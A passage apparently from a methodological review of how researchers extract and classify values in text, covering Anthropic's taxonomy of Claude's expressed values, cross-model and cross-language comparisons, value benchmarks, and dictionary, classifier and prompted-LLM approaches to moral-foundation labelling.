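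In the other example, the user wants shorter product titles for party decorations and a fake dessert. The chatbot supplies them, and the extracted values are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. These labels mostly indicate that the chatbot did a small job properly. With a narrower prompt that counted only values the chatbot states outright, the researchers extracted none from the same conversation.

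### Grouping the values

A list of 3,307 values is too long to use, so Huang and colleagues grouped the values. They first turned each value into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers. The numbers for "patient autonomy" should therefore be closer to those for "personal autonomy" than to those for "profitability".

They then applied k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

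Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*_c(i)‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of value *i* and *μ*_c(i) is the centre of the group that contains it.

K-means produced only rough neighbourhoods. A program used these to draft names and descriptions for broader categories, removed near-duplicates with Claude 3.5 Haiku, assigned each value to the best-fitting category, and renamed each category to match its final contents. It then grouped the categories in the same way. Finally, the researchers reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote unclear, wordy or wrong names and descriptions.

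The resulting scheme has 266 clusters at the first level, 26 at the next and 5 at the top. The preprint and the published paper both give 266, so that figure is more reliable if later work gives a different one.

| Top group | Share of all value labels | Some of its contents | A sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, resourcefulness, craft mastery | "Fix the gutter first, it's cheap and it'll stop most of the damp." |
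| Epistemic | 22.2% | Critical thinking, conciseness, methodical rigour | "Check the date of the battle again." |
| Social | 21.4% | Empathy, cooperation, religious tolerance | "Ask your sister how she sees it." |
| Protective | 13.9% | Security, legal compliance, human rights | "Never mix those two cleaning products." |
| Personal | 11.1% | Autonomy, hope, artistic expression | "It is your money and your decision." |

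In a caption to its web summary, Anthropic describes the group figures as percentages of conversations. In the paper, they are percentages of all value labels, so they add up to 100%.

The taxonomy can classify two sentences that were hard to place in the older schemes. Autonomy has its own cluster, which includes personal, patient, team and learner autonomy, and accuracy fits easily among the epistemic values.

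The number five was a decision, though. Huang and colleagues told the program to produce five top groups in a hierarchy of four levels, and a formula set the sizes in between:

*n*_l / *n*_(l−1) = (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L*−1))

The scheme has four levels (*L* = 4), with 3,307 values at the base and 5 groups at the top. Each level should therefore have about 11.5 percent as many categories as the one below it, which gives roughly 380, 44 and 5. The two middle levels are actually smaller, probably because the program merged duplicates. The researchers would have got about eight top groups if they had asked for eight, so the study can't show that Claude's values come in five kinds.

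The borders between groups also affect the totals. One cluster about compliance is in the practical group, and another is in the protective group. Clarity appears to count as epistemic, although clarity in a business letter could also be practical. Claude expressed clarity in 16.6 percent of conversations, which is about 4 percent of all labels at four labels per conversation. Moving it to the practical group would reduce the epistemic share from 22 to about 18 percent, below the social share.

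### Why helpfulness comes first

The preprint by Huang and colleagues lists the ten most common values with the percentage of conversations in which each appeared.

| Value | Share of conversations | Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Efficiency | 6.6% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | Technical excellence | 6.1% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Authenticity | 6.0% |
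| Clarity | 16.6% | Analytical rigour | 5.5% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Accuracy | 5.3% |

The five values on the left make up nearly 24 percent of all labels, while three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04 percent of the time.

The 23.4 percent figure for helpfulness is the share of conversations in which the extracting model chose that word as one of the handful it wrote down. The share in which Claude valued helping is almost certainly higher, since it was presumably trying to help in almost every conversation. When an annotator makes up its own labels, a missing label is weak evidence that the value is missing. Values with one obvious name also rank higher than values with many names. To get a total for autonomy, one has to add up "user autonomy", "personal autonomy", "individual liberty" and several other labels.

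Huang and colleagues considered leaving out the ordinary helpfulness that people expect of any assistant, but kept it because such values are a large part of what Claude expresses. That choice is defensible, but it largely determines which values rank highest. When they counted only values that Claude stated outright, and ignored routine politeness and professionalism, the prominent values were instead intellectual honesty (2.6 percent), harm prevention (0.9 percent) and epistemic humility (0.8 percent).

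### What the 98.8 percent refers to

According to the paper, six human reviewers checked the values extracted from 80 conversations and found them accurate 98.8 percent of the time, which corresponds to 79 conversations. The reviewers could see the extracted values and the model's reasoning. They considered which values they would have named themselves, then judged whether the model's list covered those values and whether the model had read too much or too little into the text.

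This test is easier to pass than it sounds because people tend to accept a plausible list when they see one. Agreement would probably have been lower if the reviewers had written their own lists before looking at the model's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed with each other. The conversations came from users who had submitted them as feedback, and these users may not be typical.

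The check supports the claim that the lists look reasonable to a careful reader. It did not test whether the figure of 23.4 percent of conversations for helpfulness is accurate, or whether the five groups are good ones. In a separate check on 90 conversations, the subjectivity filter classified 97.8 percent correctly.

The reviewers also ran into the problem of ownership raised by the bishop's sermon. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the extracting model may list "religious devotion". That value shapes the text, so it meets the study's definition, but Huang and colleagues say it isn't clear that Claude holds it. They found the distinction between a text's values and Claude's own especially unclear for marketing copy and other text meant for real-world use, and less so for short stories.

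### Values that depend on the task

Rare values can still be typical of a particular task. To find these, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would do so by chance. For each pair they calculated an adjusted residual:

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))

*O* is the observed number of conversations with both the value and the task, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the overall shares of conversations with the value and with the task. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and 200 express "healthy boundaries". By chance, 10 conversations would have both. If 60 do, *r* is about 16, well above the study's threshold of 4.33. The threshold is strict because it allows for thousands of comparisons.

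By this measure, Claude expressed healthy boundaries and mutual respect unusually often in relationship advice, historical accuracy in discussions of disputed events, and human agency in conversations about the ethics of technology. Residuals are better for finding such links than for comparing their strength. If the invented example had ten times as many conversations and the same percentages, its residual would rise to about 52, even though the link would be no stronger.

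Models are hard to compare because people use them for different tasks. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, strongly resisted users' values in 9.5 percent of its conversations, compared with 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus unusually often for academic papers and fiction. In creative writing alone, Opus strongly resisted users in 7.9 percent of conversations, slightly less often than the other models, and it never did so in software development.

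Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" than the other models even after they matched the tasks. That is true of its enthusiasm in creative writing, where Opus strongly supported users' values in 58.7 percent of conversations and the other models did so in about 40 percent. Its extra resistance disappears in both matched tasks, so it may well come from what people asked Opus to do.

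### Four axes in place of thousands of values

In *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, Anthropic tried to make such comparisons fairer. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339, then sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, about 5,000 for each pairing of three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to the news site The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

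A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, about 105 million decisions in total. This largely removes the problem with helpfulness, because the model can't leave a value off its list.

The researchers also controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. A simple way to do this is to use a statistical model to predict how likely a value is in that kind of conversation, then analyse the difference between the label and the prediction. If Claude expresses caution in 30 percent of medical conversations and 2 percent of conversations about poetry, a cautious reply about a poem is further from the prediction than a cautious reply about a rash.

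Controlling for users' values may remove a little of the difference between models that the researchers wanted to find. For example, a user may start to talk about precision because Claude has just been precise. The 2025 method did not record who raised a value first, and the newer data may not either.

Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few combined ones, to find which values tend to occur together, and kept four axes. The table gives the models' average positions on these axes, where the post reports them, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

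| Axis | Typical values at each end | Models | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6 (0.14) and Opus 4.6 (0.09) towards deference, Opus 4.7 (0.24) towards caution | Arabic / English |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement / rigour, accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 (0.17) towards warmth, Opus 4.6 (0.10) towards rigour | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
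| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | Opus 4.7 (0.23) towards depth, Sonnet 4.6 (0.14) and Opus 4.6 (0.08) towards brevity | English / Arabic |
| Candour–execution | Intellectual honesty, humility / results orientation, optimisation | Opus 4.7 towards candour, Opus 4.6 towards execution | Dutch / Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth–rigour and candour–execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, joked more and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality. The company doesn't know how much of the difference comes from uneven training data and how much is a reasonable response to different conversational habits.

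### How to read a position on an axis

An axis shows the balance between two groups of values but gives little information about how often a model expresses either. The invented models below illustrate this with a simplified score, the percentage of replies that express warmth minus the percentage that express rigour.

| Model | Replies with warmth | Replies with rigour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
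| A | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 30% | +30 |
| D | 40% | 10% | +30 |

Models A and B have the same score, although A expresses both values six times as often. C is as warm as A but scores as warmer because it is less rigorous. A real model that scores closer to rigour than another may express more rigour, less warmth, or both. The real axes combine many values with different weights, and some values count towards more than one axis. Transparency, for example, is among the main values of both rigour and candour.

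The ends of an axis aren't always opposites either. The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candour and execution.

The differences between models are small, as Anthropic says. The largest gap it reports is 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on caution. If each model's caution scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve with equal spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Which of the three models wrote a reply accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in caution. Someone who uses one model every day might still notice the difference, but a single reply would not be enough to identify the model.

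Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards rigour, but the figures seem to put Opus 4.6 slightly further. Each model contributed the same number of conversations, so the three models' positions on an axis should average to about zero, as they do for deference–caution and depth–brevity. That would place Opus 4.7 about 0.07 towards rigour, compared with 0.10 for Opus 4.6. Rounding doesn't seem large enough to explain the discrepancy.

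### What 15 percent of the variation means

Anthropic reports that a conversation's positions on the four axes account for 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder, this is 15 percent of the variation that remains after the controls. Each conversation has 339 numbers, one for each value, and the total variation is the sum of these numbers' variances across conversations.

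The figure doesn't measure how accurate the labels are. It is also better than it looks, because if all 339 values varied independently and by the same amount, any four axes would capture only 4/339, or about 1.2 percent, of the variation. The axes therefore pick up real patterns in which values occur together. Common values may account for much of this, because a value that appears in half of all conversations varies far more than one that appears in 1 percent of them, unless the researchers rescaled the values first. Anthropic does note that a small set of values drives each axis.

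The other 85 percent limits how the axes can be used. Two replies with identical positions might still differ over fairness, patience or artistic freedom. Two models could have the same profile on all four axes and differ on a value that matters to a particular user, such as patient autonomy. Anyone interested in that value needs its own label rather than the axes.

### Claude models as annotators of Claude

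In both studies, Claude models labelled replies written by Claude models. Huang and colleagues point out that their extracting model might find helpfulness too readily, because Anthropic's training emphasises it, but also that Claude might understand Claude's replies better than an outsider would. Both could be true, and the 98.8 percent figure is not enough to tell, because the reviewers started from Claude's lists.

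The same problem weakens one of their conclusions. They found that many extracted values fit the aims that guided Claude's training (being helpful, harmless and honest), and took this as a sign that the system generally behaves as intended. But Anthropic had trained the model that extracted the values with the same aims, so it may describe any decent reply in those terms, including replies by other companies' models.

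Labeling errors bias a comparison between models when they affect some models more than others. An annotator that overstates honesty equally for every model leaves their order unchanged, but if it overstates warmth in replies that resemble its own, models that write like it will score too high. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels in the 2026 study. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models studied, and it was rated the warmest.

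Measured differences between languages have a similar weakness, since an annotator might mistake ordinary Hindi courtesies for warmth. The researchers tested for this by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages. An unbiased annotator should assign nearly the same labels to each version, because translation changes little besides the language. Even after this test and a manual review, the company doesn't rule out that some bias remains.

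Anthropic also argues that the profiles match how people see the models. Users have complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The users' complaints are useful but informal evidence. Anthropic's description is weaker support, because the developers of Sonnet 4.6 and the model that labels its replies may share an idea of what Sonnet 4.6 is supposed to be like.

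A better check would use annotators from outside the Claude family. Researchers outside Anthropic can't read private Claude.ai conversations, but they could run Anthropic's published prompts on the public WildChat dataset with several companies' models and compare the resulting lists of values.

### Building a scheme from words or official documents

Personality psychologists have long worked from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people invent words for the differences between people that matter most to them. ValueLex, which Biedma, Yi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to language models. They had more than 30 models generate words for values, then used factor analysis (a method for finding items that rise and fall together) and clustering by meaning to reduce the words to three dimensions: competence, character and integrity.

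Ye and colleagues (2025) also used language models to build a vocabulary of values, in what they call the generative psycho-lexical approach. Their scheme has five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They reported that it predicted the safety of models' behaviour better than Schwartz's values did.

These schemes draw on many models, so they depend less on one product than Anthropic's taxonomy does. But 30 language models are less independent of one another than 30 people, because companies train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. A pattern that appears in all of them may therefore have a single source. The values a model names when asked about values can also differ from those it expresses while helping with a tax form.

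Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, worked from the top down. They started from published official frameworks and sociological literature and divided broad values into narrower ones, in up to four levels. The scheme is meant for Chinese culture and has three dimensions with 16 core values:

- Social order: human rights, freedom, democracy, equality, integrity, rule of law, justice
- Survival guarantee: security, peace, health, environmental protection
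- Civilisation progress: development, civility, benevolence, dedication, harmony

Further divisions produce 158 derived values. Harmony, for instance, splits into harmony between people and harmony of body and mind. The official sources probably include the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, since nine of the 16 values have the same names. Clarity, accuracy and thoroughness are not among the 16.

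Yang and colleagues also use the scheme to grade models. Experts wrote 2,895 questions that give the model a role, such as a doctor or diplomat, and use a hidden trap to try to lead it away from a value. A judge model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it defends the correct position. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 87 across the three dimensions, Kimi K2 Thinking came next with about 61, and most of the 16 models scored below 50. The scores measure how well answers meet a standard, so a model that mentioned justice in every reply could still score badly.

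*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from the same laboratory at Tianjin University, makes this normative side explicit by describing proper conduct for each value. It also uses 158 values in 16 groups. The description of personal safety, for example, includes the rule that one should not use violence or threats, whereas a codebook for counting expressed values only needs to explain how to recognise an appeal to safety.

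*ABench* also provides some evidence on whether models favour their own family when judging. The judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was one of the 16 models tested and gave its own answers an average of 43.9. When Yang and colleagues had two other companies' models rescore 15 percent of the questions, Doubao's answers received 44.3 and 44.1, so it hadn't noticeably favoured itself. But Doubao had also written the scoring criteria for each question, and a judge with detailed criteria has less room for bias than an annotator that makes up its own list of values.

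### Strengths and weaknesses of inductive schemes

The main argument for inductive schemes is that much of what AI systems write concerns doing a task well. Practical and epistemic values make up 53.6 percent of the labels in *Values in the Wild*, but the established schemes have few categories for them. Even Schwartz's achievement category covers personal success rather than the thoroughness of an answer.

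The other schemes built from model output also have categories for skill or reasoning. ValueLex has a dimension for competence, and Ye and colleagues have factors for self-competence and rationality. Because separate teams found these categories using different methods and models, such values are unlikely to be only a quirk of Claude or of one clustering program, though the agreement does little to support the particular percentages.

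Open-ended extraction can also find values that researchers would be unlikely to include in a list made in advance. Huang and colleagues found rare values such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality", all below 0.16 percent, and passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible signs that users had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

Not all of these labels are clearly values. Thoroughness can be a reason for doing something, as in "Test every valve, because one leak could flood the basement." But when an annotator adds "thoroughness" to any long answer, the label describes the quality of the work. The published counts don't separate these uses, and the fake dessert example suggests that the second is common. The 53.6 percent share therefore probably overstates how often Claude treats practical and epistemic considerations as reasons.

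Breadth also has a drawback, which is that some matches with older lists are loose. Huang and colleagues say that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. But they pair Schwartz's stimulation with clusters for intellectual curiosity and playfulness, and a person can be deeply curious about a subject without seeking excitement.

Inductive schemes also depend on which product the data came from and who used it. If another chatbot's users asked for less code and more companionship, the same method would produce a different list of values, in different proportions. The labels are short English phrases even when the conversation is in another language, so a Japanese or Arabic concept with no close English equivalent may get a label that only roughly matches it.

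Once other researchers adopt an inductive taxonomy, it becomes a fixed list like any other. Some have already cut Anthropic's taxonomy down to 48 values to label debates between models. The 339 values in the 2026 study come from what one generation of Claude models wrote during one week in February 2025. If Opus 4.7 expresses a value that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, annotators using the list will have no label for it.

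## How is a text assigned to a category?

Any list of values, borrowed or newly built, needs an annotator to attach it to texts, and for large collections that annotator is a computer program. Researchers first had programs count words from lists. Later they trained classifiers on texts that people had labelled, and now they often ask a general-purpose language model. All three methods have to cope with sentences like this invented complaint:

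> Lovely of the council to protect the elderly by not gritting the road outside the care home.

The writer is angry that old people may fall on the ice, so the value is care, which the council has violated. But "lovely" is ironic, "not" reverses what the council did, and readers have to infer the danger.

### Counting words from a list

In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek introduced the Moral Foundations Dictionary, for which experts had chosen about 32 words per foundation. A program scores a sentence *s* for a category *c* by counting the listed words and dividing by the sentence's length, *n*:

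*f*_c(*s*) = (words in *s* that are on the list for *c*) / *n*

A larger version followed in 2019, and the extended dictionary (eMFD) in 2021. Chen and colleagues print 88 words that all three versions share. "Protect" and "care" are both on the care list, and "protect" is also on the authority list. The complaint has 17 words, so it scores 2/17 (0.12) for care and 1/17 (0.06) for authority.

Care is the right category, but one of the two matches comes from the name of a building. "The road to the nursing home was like glass again this morning" makes much the same complaint and scores zero. A dictionary that lists virtues and vices separately would also count "protect" as praise for the council. Irony and negation of this kind affect a label's direction more than its category, because sarcastic praise for protecting people is still about protecting people. Other negations do lead to the wrong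 category, as when "Loyalty has nothing to do with it" counts towards loyalty although the writer is dismissing it.

The same problem occurs with real posts. Chen and colleagues reproduce one about people who looted, stole and scammed after Hurricane Sandy. It has labels for care, fairness and sanctity but contains none of the 88 shared words. Another post, which begins "Someone dying of a disease doesn't change that we've massively over reacted", has no moral label, even though the word "disease" counts towards sanctity.

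The eMFD replaced simple membership with graded weights. Frederic Hopp and colleagues had hundreds of ordinary readers highlight moral passages in about 1,000 news articles, then used the highlights to give each of 3,270 words a weight for every foundation. Roughly, a word has a high weight for care if readers looking for care often highlighted it. The weights below are invented.

| Word | On the care list? | On the authority list? | Weight for care | Weight for authority |
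|---|---|---|---|---|
| protect | Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| care | Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| elderly | No | No | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| council | No | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score for the complaint | | | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The score here is the average weight of the text's words that appear in the dictionary. "Elderly" and "council" now contribute, though few experts would put either on a list of moral words, and "protect" can count partly towards care. But the program still ignores "not" and the tone of "lovely", so a sincere thank-you note with the same weighted words would get the same score.

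Chen and colleagues fitted their own weights for the words in the 2019 dictionary, using labelled posts and news passages. Some of the results make sense, such as the high weights for "compassion" under care (1.42) and "traitor" under loyalty (2.15). But "disease", which the experts had listed as a sign of sanctity, made that label less likely, with a weight of −0.47. Fitted weights can also reflect chance patterns in the data. For fairness, "steal" had a weight of 1.40 and "stealing" −0.29, a gap that is hard to explain by a difference in meaning.

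### Training a classifier on labelled posts

A classifier can learn from whole sentences if it has enough labelled examples. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (2020) contains about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 American election and Hurricane Sandy. Thirteen trained students labelled them, with at least three labels per tweet. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (2022) contains about 18,000 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday moral questions. The project began with 27 student annotators, who had two months of lectures, discussion and practice.

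Most of these classifiers start from an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, *h*. DeBERTa-base, the encoder that Yeste and Rosso use, produces 768 of them. A final layer then calculates a probability for each category:

*p*_c = σ(*w*_c · *h* + *b*_c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w*_c, the constant *b*_c and the encoder to raise the probability of the labels people assigned and lower that of the others.

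Because *h* depends on how the words fit together, the classifier can learn that "care home" is a place and that "lovely of you" often introduces a complaint. But it can learn this only from the texts it is trained on. If those are tweets about American elections, they may not include any about ungritted roads, and the classifier would not learn to connect ice with care.

Tuan Dung Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer (2024), a set of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation, trained on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and the eMFD's news passages. Several of them also worked on MoVa, which compares a prompted language model with Mformer, so they were testing a new method against their own earlier one.

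### Asking a language model

A prompted language model needs a description of the task but no labelled examples. It can also use general knowledge about ice and old people, so it is more likely than a word list to find care in the sentence about the nursing home.

It can still give too much weight to moral words. To test whether examples help, Chen and colleagues included some labelled posts in their prompts. In one post, the writer recalls Emmanuel Macron saying that he did not think voters for the far-right FN were evil, and mocks his opponent's sarcastic reply. The post has a sanctity label, and the reason given in the prompt is that it mentions whether the voters were evil. Nobody in the post seriously claims they were. A model that followed this example would mistake a denied accusation for an appeal to sanctity, much as the models tested on the German passages responded to quoted moral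 words.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yeste and Rosso report separate scores for negated or ironic sentences in their main results. Examples like these show that the errors happen, but not how often.

MoVa tests whether one prompting method works across many kinds of text and several schemes. Its 16 datasets include three questionnaires.

| Scheme | Labelled texts | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
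| Moral Foundations Theory | 34,987 tweets; 34,262 news passages; 17,886 Reddit comments; two sets of short rules of conduct (29,239 and 11,375); 320 arguments; 132 one-line scenarios; 2,700 longer passages on social norms | Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
| Schwartz values | 5,270 arguments; 4,472 language-model answers; 21,374 scenarios | Portrait Values Questionnaire |
| Morality as Cooperation | 2,436 ethnographic passages | MAC questionnaire |
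| Gert's rules | 1,767 scenarios with a choice of action | None |

### One question or five?

Earlier researchers asked about each foundation in a separate request, along the lines of "Does this text express care? Answer 1 or 0." Chen and colleagues instead listed all five foundations in one prompt and had the model answer 1 or 0 for each. They tested this mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They report that F1 on the Reddit corpus rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Across the five foundations, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.25.

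The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. An appendix gives 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity when GPT-4o-mini answers one question at a time. The lower sanctity figure in the main text may come from an earlier study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and a similar prompt. With the appendix baselines, the authority figure still more than doubles, but the sanctity figure rises by a little under half instead of nearly tripling.

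Chen and colleagues also derive a useful standard for judging such scores. Suppose a category appears in a share *r* of texts, and a program assigns it at random to the same share. On average, a share *r* of its labels will be correct and it will find a share *r* of the real cases, so precision and recall both equal *r*:

F1 = 2*r*² / (2*r*) = *r*

Nineteen percent of the Reddit comments are labeled "authority", so random guessing would score about 0.19. The table compares random guessing with two ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini.

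| Foundation | Random guessing | One question at a time | One at a time, with the other four labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

With separate questions, the model did no better than chance on authority. The joint prompt corrected this, but its score of 0.43 for that foundation is still modest.

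The last column comes from an experiment on why the joint prompt works. In a classifier chain, an established method in machine learning, each classifier sees the text and the labels that earlier classifiers have predicted:

*ŷ*_ℓ = *h*_ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*_(ℓ−1))

Here *x* is the text, *ŷ*_ℓ is the predicted label for category ℓ, and *h*_ℓ is the classifier for that category. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea by asking about one foundation at a time while telling the model the joint prompt's answers for the other four. This method's scores were close to the joint prompt's. They infer that the model uses relationships between the labels, because foundations tend to occur together.

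That is plausible but probably only part of the explanation. In the three large corpora, the strongest link between any two foundations is between sanctity and loyalty, with a coefficient of only 0.24, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Such weak links seem unlikely to double an F1 score. Perhaps the full list also helps by showing the model which categories it has to distinguish from authority. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the labels it supplied came from the joint prompt and named the other categories.

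Adding definitions, examples or dictionary words to the joint prompt made no significant difference for the moral foundations, and asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering made the results worse. For Morality as Cooperation, the prompt with definitions had the highest F1 in four of the seven domains. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may have contained less text about this scheme. If so, researchers using a new scheme should include definitions in the prompt, because the training data will contain little or nothing about it.

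### Where training still wins

Chen and colleagues compare the joint prompt with Mformer by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen text with the label above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Mformer did better than the prompt on tweets, Reddit comments and news passages like those it was trained on.

On new kinds of text, the prompt usually scored higher than Mformer. It did so on all five foundations for both sets of rules and for the one-line scenarios. On the 320 arguments, Mformer still scored slightly higher for loyalty (0.85 to 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 to 0.82). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the arguments' greater length, but with so few texts, such small differences could easily be chance.

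GPT-4o-mini also received extra training on Mformer's data. With 50 or 300 examples, it often did worse on the new kinds of text than it did with no extra training, especially for sanctity and loyalty. With 30,000 examples, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, but prompting the model without extra training still gave the best score of all in 12 of the 20. The extra training seems to have taught the model patterns specific to tweets and news. Training therefore makes sense for a researcher who has thousands of labelled tweets and wants to classify more tweets, but a prompt alone may work better for sermons or chatbot advice.

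The joint prompt also worked for Schwartz's values. On 503 American arguments, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.44 over 20 values, higher than an older encoder trained on the same kind of argument. The 0.44 is slightly inflated because the official scoring program averages precision and recall over the values and then calculates F1 from the two averages, which never gives a lower result than averaging the F1 scores. With the invented figures for care, fairness and humility in the earlier macro-F1 example, this method gives 0.59 instead of 0.57.

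### Questionnaire items with several labels

Each question in a values questionnaire is supposed to measure one value. Chen and colleagues ran the joint prompt on three well-known questionnaires and found that many questions also got labels for other values.

| Questionnaire | Items with more than one label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 4 of 30 | "It can never be right to kill a human being" (care, sanctity) |
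| MAC questionnaire | 12 of 42 | Taking more than others (fairness, group, property) |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 17 of 40 | Trying hard to do what one's religion requires (tradition, conformity) |

The model reportedly always identified the intended value, but one published result seems to contradict this. For an item about being satisfied with what one has, the model chose only conformity, while Schwartz's scoring key counts the item under tradition. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of skill, because these questionnaires are widely available and the model may have been trained on them and their scoring keys.

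The extra labels matter because a question that measures two values can make them look more closely related than they are. But a label only shows that a question's wording is relevant to a value. To find out whether the question measures both values, researchers have to examine how people's answers to it vary with their answers to the other questions. Schwartz's theory also predicts some overlap between neighbouring values in his questionnaire.

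Chen and colleagues used language models to help reword some of the items, with mixed success. One item, about a man who likes to be curious, had labels for both self-direction and stimulation. The new version has only one label, but it is about forming opinions through careful reasoning and no longer covers curiosity.

### Nineteen values in single sentences

In ValueEval, Touché's value-detection competition, entrants classified arguments in 2023 and individual sentences in 2024. The sentences come from 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. About 14 percent of the sentences in the English edition were originally in English, and the rest were machine-translated. The best official English entry, from a team that included Yeste and Rosso, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.28.

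Their 2026 study raised this to 0.332 by averaging the probabilities from three versions of the same encoder. One version saw only the sentence, another also used LIWC, a commercial dictionary of psychological word categories, and the third also used the two previous sentences. Most of the gain over 0.28 came from the lower decision threshold described earlier. The same adjustment raised the score of another encoder, RoBERTa, from 0.267 to 0.309, so the benefit isn't limited to DeBERTa.

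About half of the sentences express no value, so Yeste and Rosso trained a filter to screen them out, setting all nineteen probabilities to zero for any sentence it rejected. The filtered system scored 0.302, compared with 0.316 for a direct classifier with the same extra features.

A filter can remove false labels, but it may also discard correct ones, and it can't add any that the classifier missed. If a classifier finds 50 percent of the sentences that express tradition and a filter wrongly discards a tenth of those, the combined system finds only 45 percent. Yeste and Rosso attribute the lower score to such losses. But their filter passed any sentence with a probability of at least 0.10, so it may not have discarded many. The classifier behind the filter had also trained only on sentences that express some value, so it had no examples of sentences that should get no label. This difference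 in training could explain the result just as well.

In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried a different first step, in which a classifier decided which broad groups of values a sentence belonged to. The system then allowed only values from those groups. The groups were Schwartz's four higher-order categories and four broader ones that divide the circle of values into growth and self-protection, and into a focus on oneself and a focus on others. A sentence about accepting people of other faiths could keep its label for tolerance only if the classifier had also assigned it to the right group.

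| Pair of groups | Best average F1 | F1 for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Growth / self-protection | 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Focus on others / focus on oneself | 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.50 |

The groups are easier to detect than the nineteen values, but detecting the groups first and then looking only for values within them did not reliably improve the final labels. At these scores, the first step makes many mistakes, and the second can't assign a value whose group the first has ruled out.

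Yeste and Rosso think classifiers recognise the language of rules and tradition (conservation) more reliably than the language of novelty and independence (openness). The scores for the two categories are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because conservation is more common. It appears in about 20 percent of sentences and openness in about 8 percent, so random guessing would score about 0.20 and 0.08. Relative to guessing, the classifier did better on openness.

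The study also shows that validation scores can overstate the benefit of a filter. When a filter first selected sentences that express a value, the validation score for growth and self-protection was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the filter. On the full test set, both systems scored 0.58. The filtered system's validation score was probably so high because it covered only sentences that do express a value, so the classifier did not have to detect whether one was present.

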